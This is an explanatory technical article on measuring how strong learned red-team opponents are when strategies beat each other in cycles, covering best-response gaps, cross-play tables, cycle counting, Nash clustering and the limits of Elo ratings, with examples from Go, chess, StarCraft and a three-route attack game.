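# Measuring the strength of learned red teams when strategies beat each other in cycles

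## What a learned red team's result can and cannot show

A red team attacks a system so that the system's owners can find out how it fails before an enemy does. Testers of autonomous systems, such as programs that steer drones or guard networks, often run these attacks in simulation, using software opponents that learn by trial and error how to make the system fail. These opponents form a *learned red team*, or red. The system under test is blue, and the testers hold its behaviour fixed while red plays against it.

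Suppose the testers report that blue played ten thousand of these engagements and lost almost none. Either a robust blue or a weak red team could produce this record. The number of engagements does not help to choose between the two explanations, because more engagements only measure more precisely how blue fares against that same red team.

This has happened in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo outplays any human. KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the defended program never lost to the old attacker. That result alone would have made the program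 look robust. But after they retrained the attacker against the defended program, using 8% of the computing that the defence had taken, the attacker won 92% of its games.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found the same ambiguity in chess. They trained attackers against copies of a chess program saved at different points in its training. An attacker learned to beat the copy from 50,000 training steps, but none learned to beat the copies from 100,000 steps or later. The later copies may have had fewer weaknesses, or, as the researchers guessed, the attacker may never have chanced on a first win to learn from.

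### An example with three routes

A small game shows exactly what went unmeasured in such cases. An attacker (red) picks one of three routes to a site, and at the same time a defender (blue) picks one to cover. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 on the covered route and 0.8 on either of the others. A player's *payoff* is its score for an engagement. Red's payoff is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its average payoff is the share of attacks that succeed. Blue's payoff is the negative of red's. This is a *two-player zero-sum game*, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses.

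A *policy* is a rule that determines a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what the player has observed. In a realistic simulation, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a long history of sensor readings. In the three-route game, the players observe nothing before they choose, so a policy is three probabilities. A player who always makes the same choice has a *pure strategy*, and one who chooses randomly among several options has a *mixed strategy*.

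Suppose blue covers routes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If blue covers a route with probability q, an attack there succeeds with probability 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. Attacks on routes 1, 2 and 3 therefore succeed with probabilities 0.44, 0.62 and 0.74. The *best response* to a fixed opponent is the policy that gains the most against it. Here, red's best response is to attack route 3 every time, which succeeds with probability 0.74. Mixing routes can't do better, because a mixture's success probability is a weighted average of those three probabilities.

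The best a defender can guarantee is to concede 0.60 on average. The three coverage probabilities add up to 1, so at least one route gets a third or less, and an attacker who knows which route that is can take it and gain at least 0.60. A defender who covers the routes evenly concedes exactly 0.60 on each. Likewise, an attacker who picks the routes evenly gains 0.60 whatever the defender does. These two even policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. The average payoff at equilibrium, 0.60, is the *game value*.

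Now bring in a learned red team that has settled on an even split between routes 1 and 2. Its gain against blue is the average of 0.44 and 0.62, or 0.53. A best response would have gained 0.74, and the difference of 0.21 is the *best-response gap*. In symbols, if u(r, b) is red's average payoff when red plays policy r and blue plays policy b, the gap is the maximum of u(r′, b) over all possible attackers r′, minus u(r, b). What red reports can then be taken apart:

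red's result = game value + exploitability − best-response gap

where exploitability is how much more than the game value a best response gains against blue. For this red team the sum is 0.53 = 0.60 + 0.14 − 0.21. The test yields the number on the left. Even a tester who knows the game value is left with two unknowns on the right, one about blue and one about red.

A red team can report the same result against defenders with different worst cases. Suppose a different red team reports 0.62. It may have attacked route 2 every time against the blue just described, which concedes 0.74 on its worst route. Or it may have done the same against a better defender, with coverage 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which concedes 0.56, 0.62 and 0.62 on the three routes, so that 0.62 is its worst case.

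The result of 0.53 is below the game value of 0.60. A best response scores at least the game value against any defender, so anyone who knew the value would know that red could have scored higher. In most simulations nobody knows the value, and a low result makes the defender look strong.

### How a learned attacker comes to miss route 3

Such an opponent is usually trained with reinforcement learning. It starts with some policy, often a random one, and plays a batch of engagements. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high payoffs more probable, and the opponent plays another batch with the adjusted policy. This procedure gives the opponent no information about actions it has never tried.

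A learner with only three routes would soon try them all, but in a large simulation the equivalent of route 3 may be a long plan that works only if every part of it succeeds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes this difficulty in a strategy game. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units does worse when it first experiments clumsily with aircraft, so trial and error steers it away from them, even if a skilled air attack would win. The agent is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed for such an attack by chance.

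Red could also end up at 0.53 by training against an earlier blue. Suppose that blue always covered route 3. Routes 1 and 2 would each have yielded 0.8, and an even split between them would have been a best response. Against the blue now under test, the same policy does worse than choosing routes uniformly at random.

### How cycles arise

Training the two sides against each other does not necessarily avoid this problem, even though each keeps adapting to the other. Suppose that in the three-route game each side in turn moves to its best fixed choice. Red starts on route 1. Blue covers route 1, and the success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Red moves to route 2, which brings the rate back to 0.8. Blue follows to route 2, red goes on to route 3, blue follows again, and red returns to route 1. Each move shifts the success rate by 0.6 in favor of the side that makes it, so a record of the training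 would show a series of large improvements. Yet an attacker who knows the latest blue policy still succeeds at a rate of 0.8, and a defender who knows the latest red policy still holds it to 0.2. Neither side has improved, and a test at this point would mostly show which side moved last.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about the company's StarCraft program, describes the same thing in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that trains against itself moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, "chasing its tail". This can happen because the results are *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

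Whether a red team's success against some systems carries over to another depends on the kind of game the test resembles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) defines a transitive game as one where each agent has a rating and the outcome between two agents is the difference of their ratings. Elo ratings, used in chess, rest on a similar assumption. In a transitive game, the same agent is best against every opponent. If attack and defence worked that way, the red team that did best against other systems would also be the best one for this system. That inference fails in the three-route game, because the best attack on a defender who favours route 1 is a poor attack on one who favours route 3.

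Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that cycles are to be expected wherever players move simultaneously or hide information from each other. Most simulated combat has both features. In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, but Wang and colleagues still found a cycle, in which their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the attacker.

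### What "a strong red team" can mean

That Go attacker is strong in one sense but weak in another. People who call a red team strong may mean that it beats many opponents, that it is hard to beat, or that it finds the worst weakness of the system it is attacking. Each of these can be measured as a number in the three-route game.

| Attacker | Average gain against three defenders who each always cover a different route | Least it can gain against any defender | Gain against blue (coverage 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
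|---|---|---|---|
| Always route 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Even split between routes 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Even split among all three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Testing blue requires the last column. The attacker that scores highest in that column is the easiest of the three to beat. All three have the same average against a range of defenders, because each attacker's success against one defender is offset by a failure against another.

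Larger games are rarely so perfectly balanced, and a record against many opponents usually carries some information, though it does not show how exploitable a player is. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft players, but Vinyals and colleagues note that those matches did not directly measure how far an opponent could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

Two programs can also score evenly head to head but differ widely in how often a trained attacker beats them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares two programs for a competitive card game, *Legends of Code and Magic*. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network alone, while Rubin's program also searches ahead. In one set of games, Rubin's program won 50.5%. Rubin then froze each program and trained a fresh attacker against it. The attackers ended up winning 90.1%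 of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching program. The comparison is not quite clean, because in the attack runs the searching program knew its opponent's deck list, which it did not in the even match, and it considered fewer possible hidden hands per move. A version that considered more hands lost 69.3% of games to its attacker, but the win rates alone cannot show whether that version was weaker or its attacker happened to learn better. Even so, the attackers' win rates differed by 28 points between two programs that had looked about equal.

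A red team that is harder to beat can be a worse test of defenders. The attacker who picks all three routes evenly is unexploitable, meaning no defender can hold it below the game value. But it gains the same 0.60 against blue, the ideal defender, and a defender who never leaves route 1 and concedes 0.80 on the other two. A tester who used it would record the same score for all three defenders and learn nothing about any of them.

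In bigger games, an equilibrium attacker can expose some of a defender's weaknesses, because some mistakes lose reward against any sound opponent. How much it exposes varies widely. Timbers and colleagues set a near-equilibrium player against a badly flawed learned agent in two small games. It took 87% of the available reward in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, but only 30% in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. A tester who relied on it in the poker game would have missed most of the agent's weakness.

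An attacker that does find an opponent's worst weakness may be useless against any other opponent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports an analysis by Johanson and colleagues in which poker strategies built to counter one opponent exploited that opponent very well but played poorly against others. DeepMind deliberately used such specialists to train AlphaStar. Alongside the main agents, which had to win against all opponents, it trained "exploiter" agents to expose the main agents' flaws, whether or not the exploiters could beat any other opponent.

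Narrowness of this kind is dangerous for a player with something at stake, because the opponent may adapt and exploit it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies how to limit that danger. One of its compromise policies for Leduc poker gives equal weight to a model of the opponent's habits and to the possibility that the opponent plays freely. It captured 46% of a best response's gain over the game value, with 6% of the best response's exploitability. That trade-off might suit a poker player very well, but it doesn't help a tester, because a frozen system can't adapt to exploit the attacker, and the policy would miss more than half of the weakness the test is meant to find.

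## Building the results table and looking for cycles

A cycle involves several agents, so testing one red team against one blue system cannot reveal it. Finding a cycle requires a *cross-play table*, which lists the average payoff of every agent against every other, or of every red agent against every blue one. The tester chooses the agents, plays every pairing, records how uncertain each result is, and looks for cycles before ranking the agents, because a single ranking averages over any cycles and hides them.

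### Choosing the agents and filling the table

Two red agents never play each other in an attack-and-defence simulation, so neither can beat the other directly, as one chess agent can beat another. One solution is to enter agents in pairs, one red policy and one blue. In a match between two pairs, each red plays the other pair's blue, and the score is how much more the first pair's red gains than the second's. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) do something similar in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* for board games in which moving first matters. Any two agents play twice, swapping who moves first, and the table holds the average.

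The table compares four entrants in the three-route game. Entrant A attacks route 1 and covers route 2, B attacks 2 and covers 3, and C attacks 3 and covers 1. Entrant D attacks a random route and has a broken defence that covers nothing, so every attack on it succeeds with probability 0.8. Each cell gives the row entrant's margin over the column entrant.

| | A | B | C | D | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
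| A | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| C | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |

A's attack on B succeeds with probability 0.8 and B's attack on A succeeds with probability 0.2, so A's margin over B is 0.6. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, while all three beat D.

A table can only show cycles among the agents in it. The cycle through KataGo was found because Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against that program. A table of leading Go programs and professional players would not have contained it. A tester should therefore include different kinds of agents, such as scripted opponents, older versions and specialists trained against particular systems. Near-copies inflate the number of cycles. If entrant A appeared as ten almost identical saved versions, the one cycle above would become ten.

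Playing every pairing takes a lot of compute, so some cells of the results table may be left empty. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) point out that filling these cells with predictions from the agents' ratings is circular, because the ratings assume the transitivity that the table is supposed to test. They also prove that when results are not perfectly transitive, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, so the predictions would change with the schedule.

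### How many games a cell needs

When the true win rate is near one half, the 95% margin of error after n games is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Setting this to 0.05 gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, so each cell needs about 385 games for a margin of five percentage points. A hundred games give a margin of about ten points, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600 games. Twenty agents make 190 pairings, so filling the table with a five-point margin in every cell takes about 73,000 games.

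The formula assumes that games are independent and end in a win or a loss. For other payoffs, the variance of the payoff replaces 0.25. A second training run from a different random start would also have produced a different agent, and playing more games with the existing agent does not measure that variation.

Noise can easily create cycles. If three agents are exactly equal in strength, chance decides who comes out ahead in each of the three pairings. This gives eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles. Among 20 equal agents there are 1,140 sets of three, so a tester who records only which agent in each pair scored above one half should expect 285 false three-cycles. Playing more games doesn't help, because even if the measured difference between two equal agents shrinks, chance still decides which one is ahead.

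A stricter rule is to count a pairing as a win only if its 95% interval excludes an even score. The expected number of false cycles among the 20 equal agents then falls from 285 to about 0.04, but the tester also misses real cycles. Suppose each agent in a true cycle beats the next 55% of the time. With 385 games a pair, each of the three results has about an even chance of counting as a win, so the tester finds the cycle only about one time in eight. Finding it four times in five takes nearly 1,200 games a pair.

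A tester can also estimate how many cycles noise alone would produce. To do this, they fit a purely transitive model to the table, simulate many tables from it with the same number of games per cell, and count the cycles in each. If the real table has more cycles than nearly all the simulated ones, noise alone is a poor explanation for them.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports a cycle among three successive versions of a program that learned by playing itself, with win rates of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63. (The text names the same two players for the first and third results, evidently by mistake.) Each pair played at least 100 games. At 100 games, 0.54 is less than one standard error from an even score, and it would take about 600 games to tell the two apart. The cycle could therefore consist of two real advantages and one even matchup.

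### Counting three-cycles

The simplest way to detect cycles starts with a matrix M that has a 1 wherever the row's agent beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of M² for agents i and j is the number of agents that i beats and that beat j. The diagonal of M³ counts the three-step chains that lead from each agent back to itself, which are the three-cycles through that agent. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, counts every cycle three times, once for each member, so dividing it by three gives the number of three-cycles. For the four entrants above, the diagonal of M³ is 1, 1, 1, 0, so there is one three-cycle.

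The method doesn't extend to long cycles, because a chain of six steps may go round the same three-cycle twice, and finding the longest cycle in a large table is computationally intractable. This rarely matters for detection, because a table with no draws that contains a cycle of any length also contains a three-cycle. This isn't guaranteed if the table has draws, including unclear results that the stricter rule above treats as draws.

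A count of cycles is hard to interpret without knowing how many would arise by chance. *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, a 2026 preprint by Deng, Xu and colleagues, describes a benchmark for repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which agents try to predict each other's next move. It sets 54 agents of 18 types, from fixed rules to neural networks, against each other in 500-round matches. Every pair plays twice, and the tournament is run with ten random seeds. The abstract reports 177 three-cycles, but according to the *Supplementary Information*, these come from a separate table of 19 agents that the researchers used for tuning, not from the 54-agent tournament.

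The 19 agents form 969 sets of three, of which 177 (18%) are cycles. If coin tosses had decided every pairing, the expected number would have been 242, so the total alone does not establish that the cycles are real. One of the agents chooses its moves uniformly at random, which makes its true margin over every opponent exactly zero. If every measured margin were counted as a win or a loss, however small, about 38 cycles would be expected to include that agent, a quarter of the 153 pairs of its opponents.

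Rock-paper-scissors is built on a cycle, so real cycles among these agents would not be surprising. The benchmark has firmer evidence that opponents matter. The methods' rankings against two opponent pools had a correlation of only 0.65, and the method in first place changed with the pool. The statistics are also more careful than the count alone suggests. All agents within a seed share a schedule, so Deng and colleagues did not treat each method's 30 scores as independent. They averaged within seeds, compared methods on the ten paired differences, and corrected for 153 comparisons.

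### Splitting the table into transitive and cyclic parts

The Hodge decomposition, unlike counting, takes the size of the margins into account. Each agent's rating is its row average. The transitive part of a cell is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the rest is cyclic. In the table above, A, B and C all have a rating of 0.05, so the transitive part of their results against each other is zero and their margins of 0.6 are entirely cyclic. D's rating is 0.20 lower, which accounts exactly for its losses. The squared entries add up to 2.16 for the cyclic part and 0.24 for the transitive part, so the table is 90% cyclic by this measure.

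The name "cyclic" fits because the remainder for agents i and j is an average of sums around loops. Each loop passes through a third agent k, and its sum is the margin of i over j, plus that of j over k, plus that of k over i. If margins were differences between ratings, every such sum would be zero.

A table of red agents against blue ones splits in much the same way, with no need to form pairs. Each cell is the sum of the overall average, an amount for that red, an amount for that blue, and a remainder. If the remainders are all zero, the red agents finish in the same order against every blue. In the three-route game, all fixed attacks have the same average and so do all fixed defences, so all the variation is in the remainders. A tester can also look directly for reversals, where one red does better than another against one blue but worse against a second. Each such comparison uses two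 cells, and with 385 games in each, its margin of error is about seven points.

Hamilton and colleagues turn the split into a single number. They convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), split the resulting table, and divide one plus the size of the cyclic part by one plus the size of the transitive part. They call a table effectively intransitive if the result is above 1. In simulated rock-paper-scissors, the number rose above 1 as three players came to favour different moves, and it stayed at or below 1 when the players could choose only rock or scissors. The estimate needed more than 1,000 games per pair to closely match the true value, but it gave a clear indication much earlier. The method is hard to apply when one side always wins a pairing, because the log-odds are then infinite.

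The cyclic part can be large even when the table contains no cycles. Suppose X beats Y by 0.1 and Z by 0.2, and Y beats Z by 0.9. The order is X, Y, Z, but the row averages are 0.10 for X, 0.27 for Y and −0.37 for Z. The split therefore rates Y above X, even though X beats both of the others, and leaves a cyclic part of magnitude 0.27 in every pairing. A large cyclic part shows that differences between ratings describe the margins badly, and cycles are only one possible cause of that.

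Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that this kind of failure is general. They also give a fully transitive table that another standard decomposition breaks into cyclic components only, though they describe such cases as rare. Their own method first rescales the margins with functions learned by a neural network. The rescaling never changes who beats whom, and after it a transitive table has no cyclic part. A tester who uses the simpler split should at least report the number of three-cycles next to it.

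### Nash clustering

Neither method so far shows whether the cycles lie among the weak agents or the strong ones. Czarnecki and colleagues introduced *Nash clustering* to show this. It treats the table as a game in which each of two players picks an agent to play for them. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of this game, and the agents picked with positive probability form the first cluster. It then removes those agents from the table and repeats the process to find the next cluster, until no agents remain.

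In the table of four entrants, the first equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero, because all three beat D. The clusters are therefore {A, B, C} and {D}. In a transitive table without draws, every cluster would contain a single agent. The order of the clusters measures strength, and the size of each cluster how much cycling there is at that strength.

A table can have several equilibria, so Czarnecki and colleagues use the unique one that spreads its probabilities most evenly (the maximum-entropy equilibrium). They prove that an earlier cluster never does worse than a later one when each side plays the best mixture of its own members. An individual agent in a later cluster may still beat one in an earlier cluster.

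Noise and copies can distort cluster sizes as much as cycle counts. If an agent in a cluster has an exact copy, the copy joins the cluster too. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to a purely transitive table, which has no cycles, the clusters grew significantly with strength.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues used these tools to study where cycles occur in games that people play. They propose that such games are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow near the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again towards the tip, as differences in style matter less and skill decides most games.

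"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes a proof that very long cycles exist. The proof concerns *n-bit communicative* games, in which each player can send the other n bits through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Each of 2ⁿ strategies is assigned a number, which it encodes in its opening moves while decoding its opponent's. Both strategies then look up the pair of numbers in a shared table and play to produce the result listed there. The table can hold any pattern of wins, draws and losses, including a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies.

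Tic-tac-toe lets players send 5.58 bits of information through their moves. Since 2⁵·⁵⁸ is just under 48, every possible results table for 47 strategies occurs somewhere in the game. For Go, the researchers let each player fill one half of the board and send information through the order in which it places 180 stones. This conveys at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For StarCraft and similar video games, they estimate at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes of play.

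These strategies share a secret code and lose on purpose when the table requires it. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that such strategies are weak and that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem shows that cycles exist in almost any game with many moves, but not that trained agents will fall into them. It also gives only a minimum for how much cycling a game allows. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, is entirely cyclic even though it allows zero bits, since the first move settles the result.

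To study more ordinary players, the researchers built tables for nine games: tic-tac-toe and a version where completing a line loses, Connect Four, small boards of Hex, Go (two sizes) and Quoridor (two sizes), and StarCraft II. For the eight board games, they generated 2,000 agents from standard search algorithms. They varied how far the agents looked ahead, gave each setting 50 random seeds, and included agents that tried to lose. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game. The seeds fixed every random choice, so two games settled each pairing and the board-game tables contain no sampling noise.

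In all nine games, the clusters were largest among agents of middling strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest agents. On the 3×3 Go board, even the strongest agents formed clusters of more than one.

How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on how well the agents represent the strategies possible in each game. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, and a thousand search programs are a highly selective sample of them. The lower tip of the spinning top appears partly because the researchers included agents that try to lose.

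The StarCraft table has a different problem. Its 900 agents come from AlphaStar's training, in which later agents trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the table describes that training rather than StarCraft itself, and that a more even sample would probably show only the upper half of the spinning top.

A spinning top can also appear in tables that don't come from a game. The researchers gave imaginary agents random strengths from a bell curve and added an independent random amount to each pairing. The table had this shape because most of the agents were near the middle and had many near-equals to form cycles with. The researchers offer this as a simple model of real games, but it also means that a bulge at middling strength may only reflect where most of the sampled agents are.

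In one tic-tac-toe calculation, the researchers avoided sampling by considering whole classes of strategies that search to a fixed depth. For each class, they calculated the cycle length guaranteed by the signalling argument. This length falls quickly as the search gets deeper, which fits the hypothesis, though longer cycles than those guaranteed could still exist.

### Cycles in human chess and xiangqi

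Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied human games because search programs may not play like people. They collected over a billion records from two online chess servers. From the larger server, Lichess, they sampled 120,000 games a month, or about 1.4 million for each year they analysed. Both three-cycles and Nash clusters peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020, and also on the second server in 2019.

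Sanjaya and colleagues built these tables by grouping players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treating each band, rather than each player, as one strategy. A band's results average over everyone in it, so the tables can't distinguish two players with similar ratings but opposite styles. Neighbouring bands are also nearly equal in strength by construction. A player rated 10 points above another should score about 51.4%, and distinguishing that from an even score takes about 4,600 games. Some of the three-cycles could easily be noise between neighbouring bands.

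Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted by Elo ratings, a circular step that Hamilton and colleagues warn against. This biases the table towards transitivity where data are scarce, probably at both ends of the rating scale. The cycles and the number of rated players both peak between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck in this range because they meet so many counter-strategies, but the cycles may also peak there because it has the most data.

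Li and colleagues applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi and found the same shape as in chess, with the most three-cycles among rating bands that won between 40% and 60% on average. Their table must be much noisier than the chess table. With 50 bands, for example, each pair of bands would have about eight games on average, which gives a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. The xiangqi result also shares the method's weaknesses, so it adds little independent support for the chess result.

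### Games in which cycles grow with skill

A tester can't assume that cycles will matter less as agents improve, because some games are not spinning tops. Czarnecki and colleagues found a clear exception in Blotto, where each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and the player with more units on a field wins that field. There are about 1,000 ways to divide the units, few enough to examine them all. The Nash clusters keep growing with strength, and cycling is most common among the strongest strategies.

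The fields in Blotto are interchangeable, so reordering them leaves a good division of forces equally good, and each ordering has others that counter it. To be unexploitable, a player has to randomize over all the orderings, as in the three-route game. Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, showed a pattern like Blotto's across 64 strategies.

Blotto may be a closer comparison for someone testing autonomous systems than the eight board games with the spinning-top shape, although Czarnecki and colleagues regard it as a game for theorists, less relevant to games people play for enjoyment. In the board games, players take turns and see the whole board. In simulated combat, the sides usually act at the same time, as in Blotto, and hide information from each other, as in poker. Combat also often involves dividing limited forces among several places, as Blotto does. StarCraft has these features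 too and did show the spinning-top shape, but only in the skewed sample from AlphaStar's training.

A tester should therefore repeat the cycle count on the strongest agents alone, with enough games per pairing to separate close results. In a table of 20 agents, the best six make only 15 pairings. At 1,200 games per pairing, that is 18,000 games, about a quarter of the number needed for the full table at 385 games per pairing.

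## Ranking agents when strategies beat each other in cycles

A tester who has filled a cross-play table usually wants a ranking, to decide which red agents to keep or which version of a blue system to field. The most common choice is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. When strategies beat each other in cycles, Elo can predict the wrong winner, and adding a few similar agents to the table can change the order of the others. Newer methods fix some of these problems, but each needs more data, gives up information or works only for certain kinds of test.

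### How Elo turns results into ratings

Elo gives each agent a rating r and predicts that agent i beats agent j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings mean a predicted win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game, agent i's rating changes by K × (S − p), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, p is i's predicted win rate, and K is a constant, often 16 or 32. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If K is 32, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points, and a win over an opponent rated 400 points higher adds 29.

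The formula assumes that one number per agent is enough to predict every pairing. This is a strong assumption because it makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at six to one, so the formula can't represent a cycle in which C is favored over A.

If three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, they all get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts an even game in every pairing, although every result is certain. *RoboPhD* (2026), which describes a system that evolves programs for querying databases, mistakenly lists the handling of rock-paper-scissors dynamics among Elo's advantages. Elo does produce ratings from such results, but nobody could recover the cycle from those ratings.

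*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that if all agents play each other equally often, Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted total score equals its actual total. Two tables of results in which each agent has the same total therefore produce the same ratings, regardless of who beat whom.

### A second scissors agent

Suppose the tester adds a second scissors agent and plays all six pairings equally often. The two scissors agents draw with each other. In a round of three games each, rock scores 2 (it beats both scissors agents), paper scores 1, and each scissors agent scores 1.5. By symmetry, if scissors has a rating of 0, rock and paper have ratings of +x and −x. Rock's predicted total must equal its actual total:

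p(rock beats paper) + 2 × p(rock beats scissors) = 2

Substituting y = 10^(x/400) gives y³ − y² − 2 = 0, so y ≈ 1.696 and x ≈ 92. Rock is now rated +92, scissors 0 and paper −92. Elo predicts that rock beats paper 74% of the time, but it never does. With ten scissors agents, rock's rating would be +384 and paper's −384, and the predicted win rate would rise to 99%, even though rock and paper play exactly as before.

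The same thing happens when testers rate a red team against a padded pool. In the three-route game, an attacker who always takes the same route averages 0.60 against three defenders who each cover a different one. Adding a second defender who covers route 1 lowers the average to 0.50 for an attacker on that route and raises it to 0.65 for attackers on routes 2 and 3. Saved versions of a defender from one training run could easily have this effect, because they tend to behave similarly.

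Copies of an agent distort Elo ratings even when the results contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo fitted to these three agents alone predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because close games against B now make up most of A's and C's results.

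These are constructed examples, but Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar failure in published results for eight Go programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo. A variant built on a value network beat one built on a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network variant beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, an extension that gives each agent two more numbers to describe a cycle, predicted all three winners correctly, but it used 24 numbers to fit 28 pairings, which gave it a lot of freedom to match the results.

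The match schedule can matter as much as the choice of agents. Hamilton and colleagues prove that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom by considering schedules that connect all the players without forming a loop. Suppose paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each 90% of the time, but rock and scissors never play each other. Paper then settles 382 points above rock, and scissors 382 points above paper. These ratings imply that scissors would beat rock 99% of the time, although it would lose 90% of those games. Leaving out a different pairing puts a different agent on top. Hamilton and colleagues also prove that every schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, so stable ratings are not evidence that the results are transitive.

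### Elo without cycles

The example of A, B and C shows that Elo can predict badly even when results are transitive. It can also get the order wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that many real games are transitive but not additive, meaning that the logarithms of the odds don't add up as Elo requires.

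Their simplest case has three players. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best in the sense that it is favored against both opponents, but it averages only 1.10 wins per round, while player 2 averages 1.40. Elo therefore rates player 2 higher by 77 points and predicts that player 1 wins 39% of their games. Elo ranks player 1 first only if its advantage is large enough. If player 2 always beat player 3, player 1 would have to win more than two thirds of its games.

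Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. In a transitive game, player i beats player j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The stronger player is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. A player with low consistency has close games against everyone. If every v is 1, the formula is Elo on a different scale. In the example above, strengths of 2, 1.19 and 0 with consistencies of 0.1, 2.47 and 1 reproduce all three win rates. Player 1 is the strongest, but its games are close because its consistency is low.

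The same two numbers can describe a cycle if v can be negative, but they are then harder to read as a ranking. For more complicated tables, the method adds more pairs. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of these pairs describes a transitive pattern.

They tested the method on the tables that Czarnecki and colleagues had built for "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops". They hid 20% of the results and predicted them from the rest. On average, the new method predicted better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and it used fewer numbers per player than the latter. The gain was largest in games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker, where cycles are common. On two randomly generated tables, the extra numbers only fitted noise.

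The evidence that strategies beat each other in cycles comes partly from human games. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million chess games between strong Lichess players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted pattern was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. But the fitted model gives each player a single pair of numbers, which can describe only a fully transitive pattern or a fully cyclic one. The chess result therefore describes only the dominant pattern, and there may be smaller cycles as well. It also comes from strong players who meet unusually often, so it doesn't contradict the cycles that Sanjaya and colleagues reported at middling ratings.

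### When Elo is good enough

Elo takes little compute and is easy to explain, and it works well if results are nearly transitive and the opponents in the table resemble those the agent will face. *Game Arena* (2026) reports 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, among eight language models. The full results contained no cycles, and Elo gave the same order as two voting rules, including one that counts how many opponents each model beats. Cycles appeared when the researchers used fewer games, as one would expect from noise.

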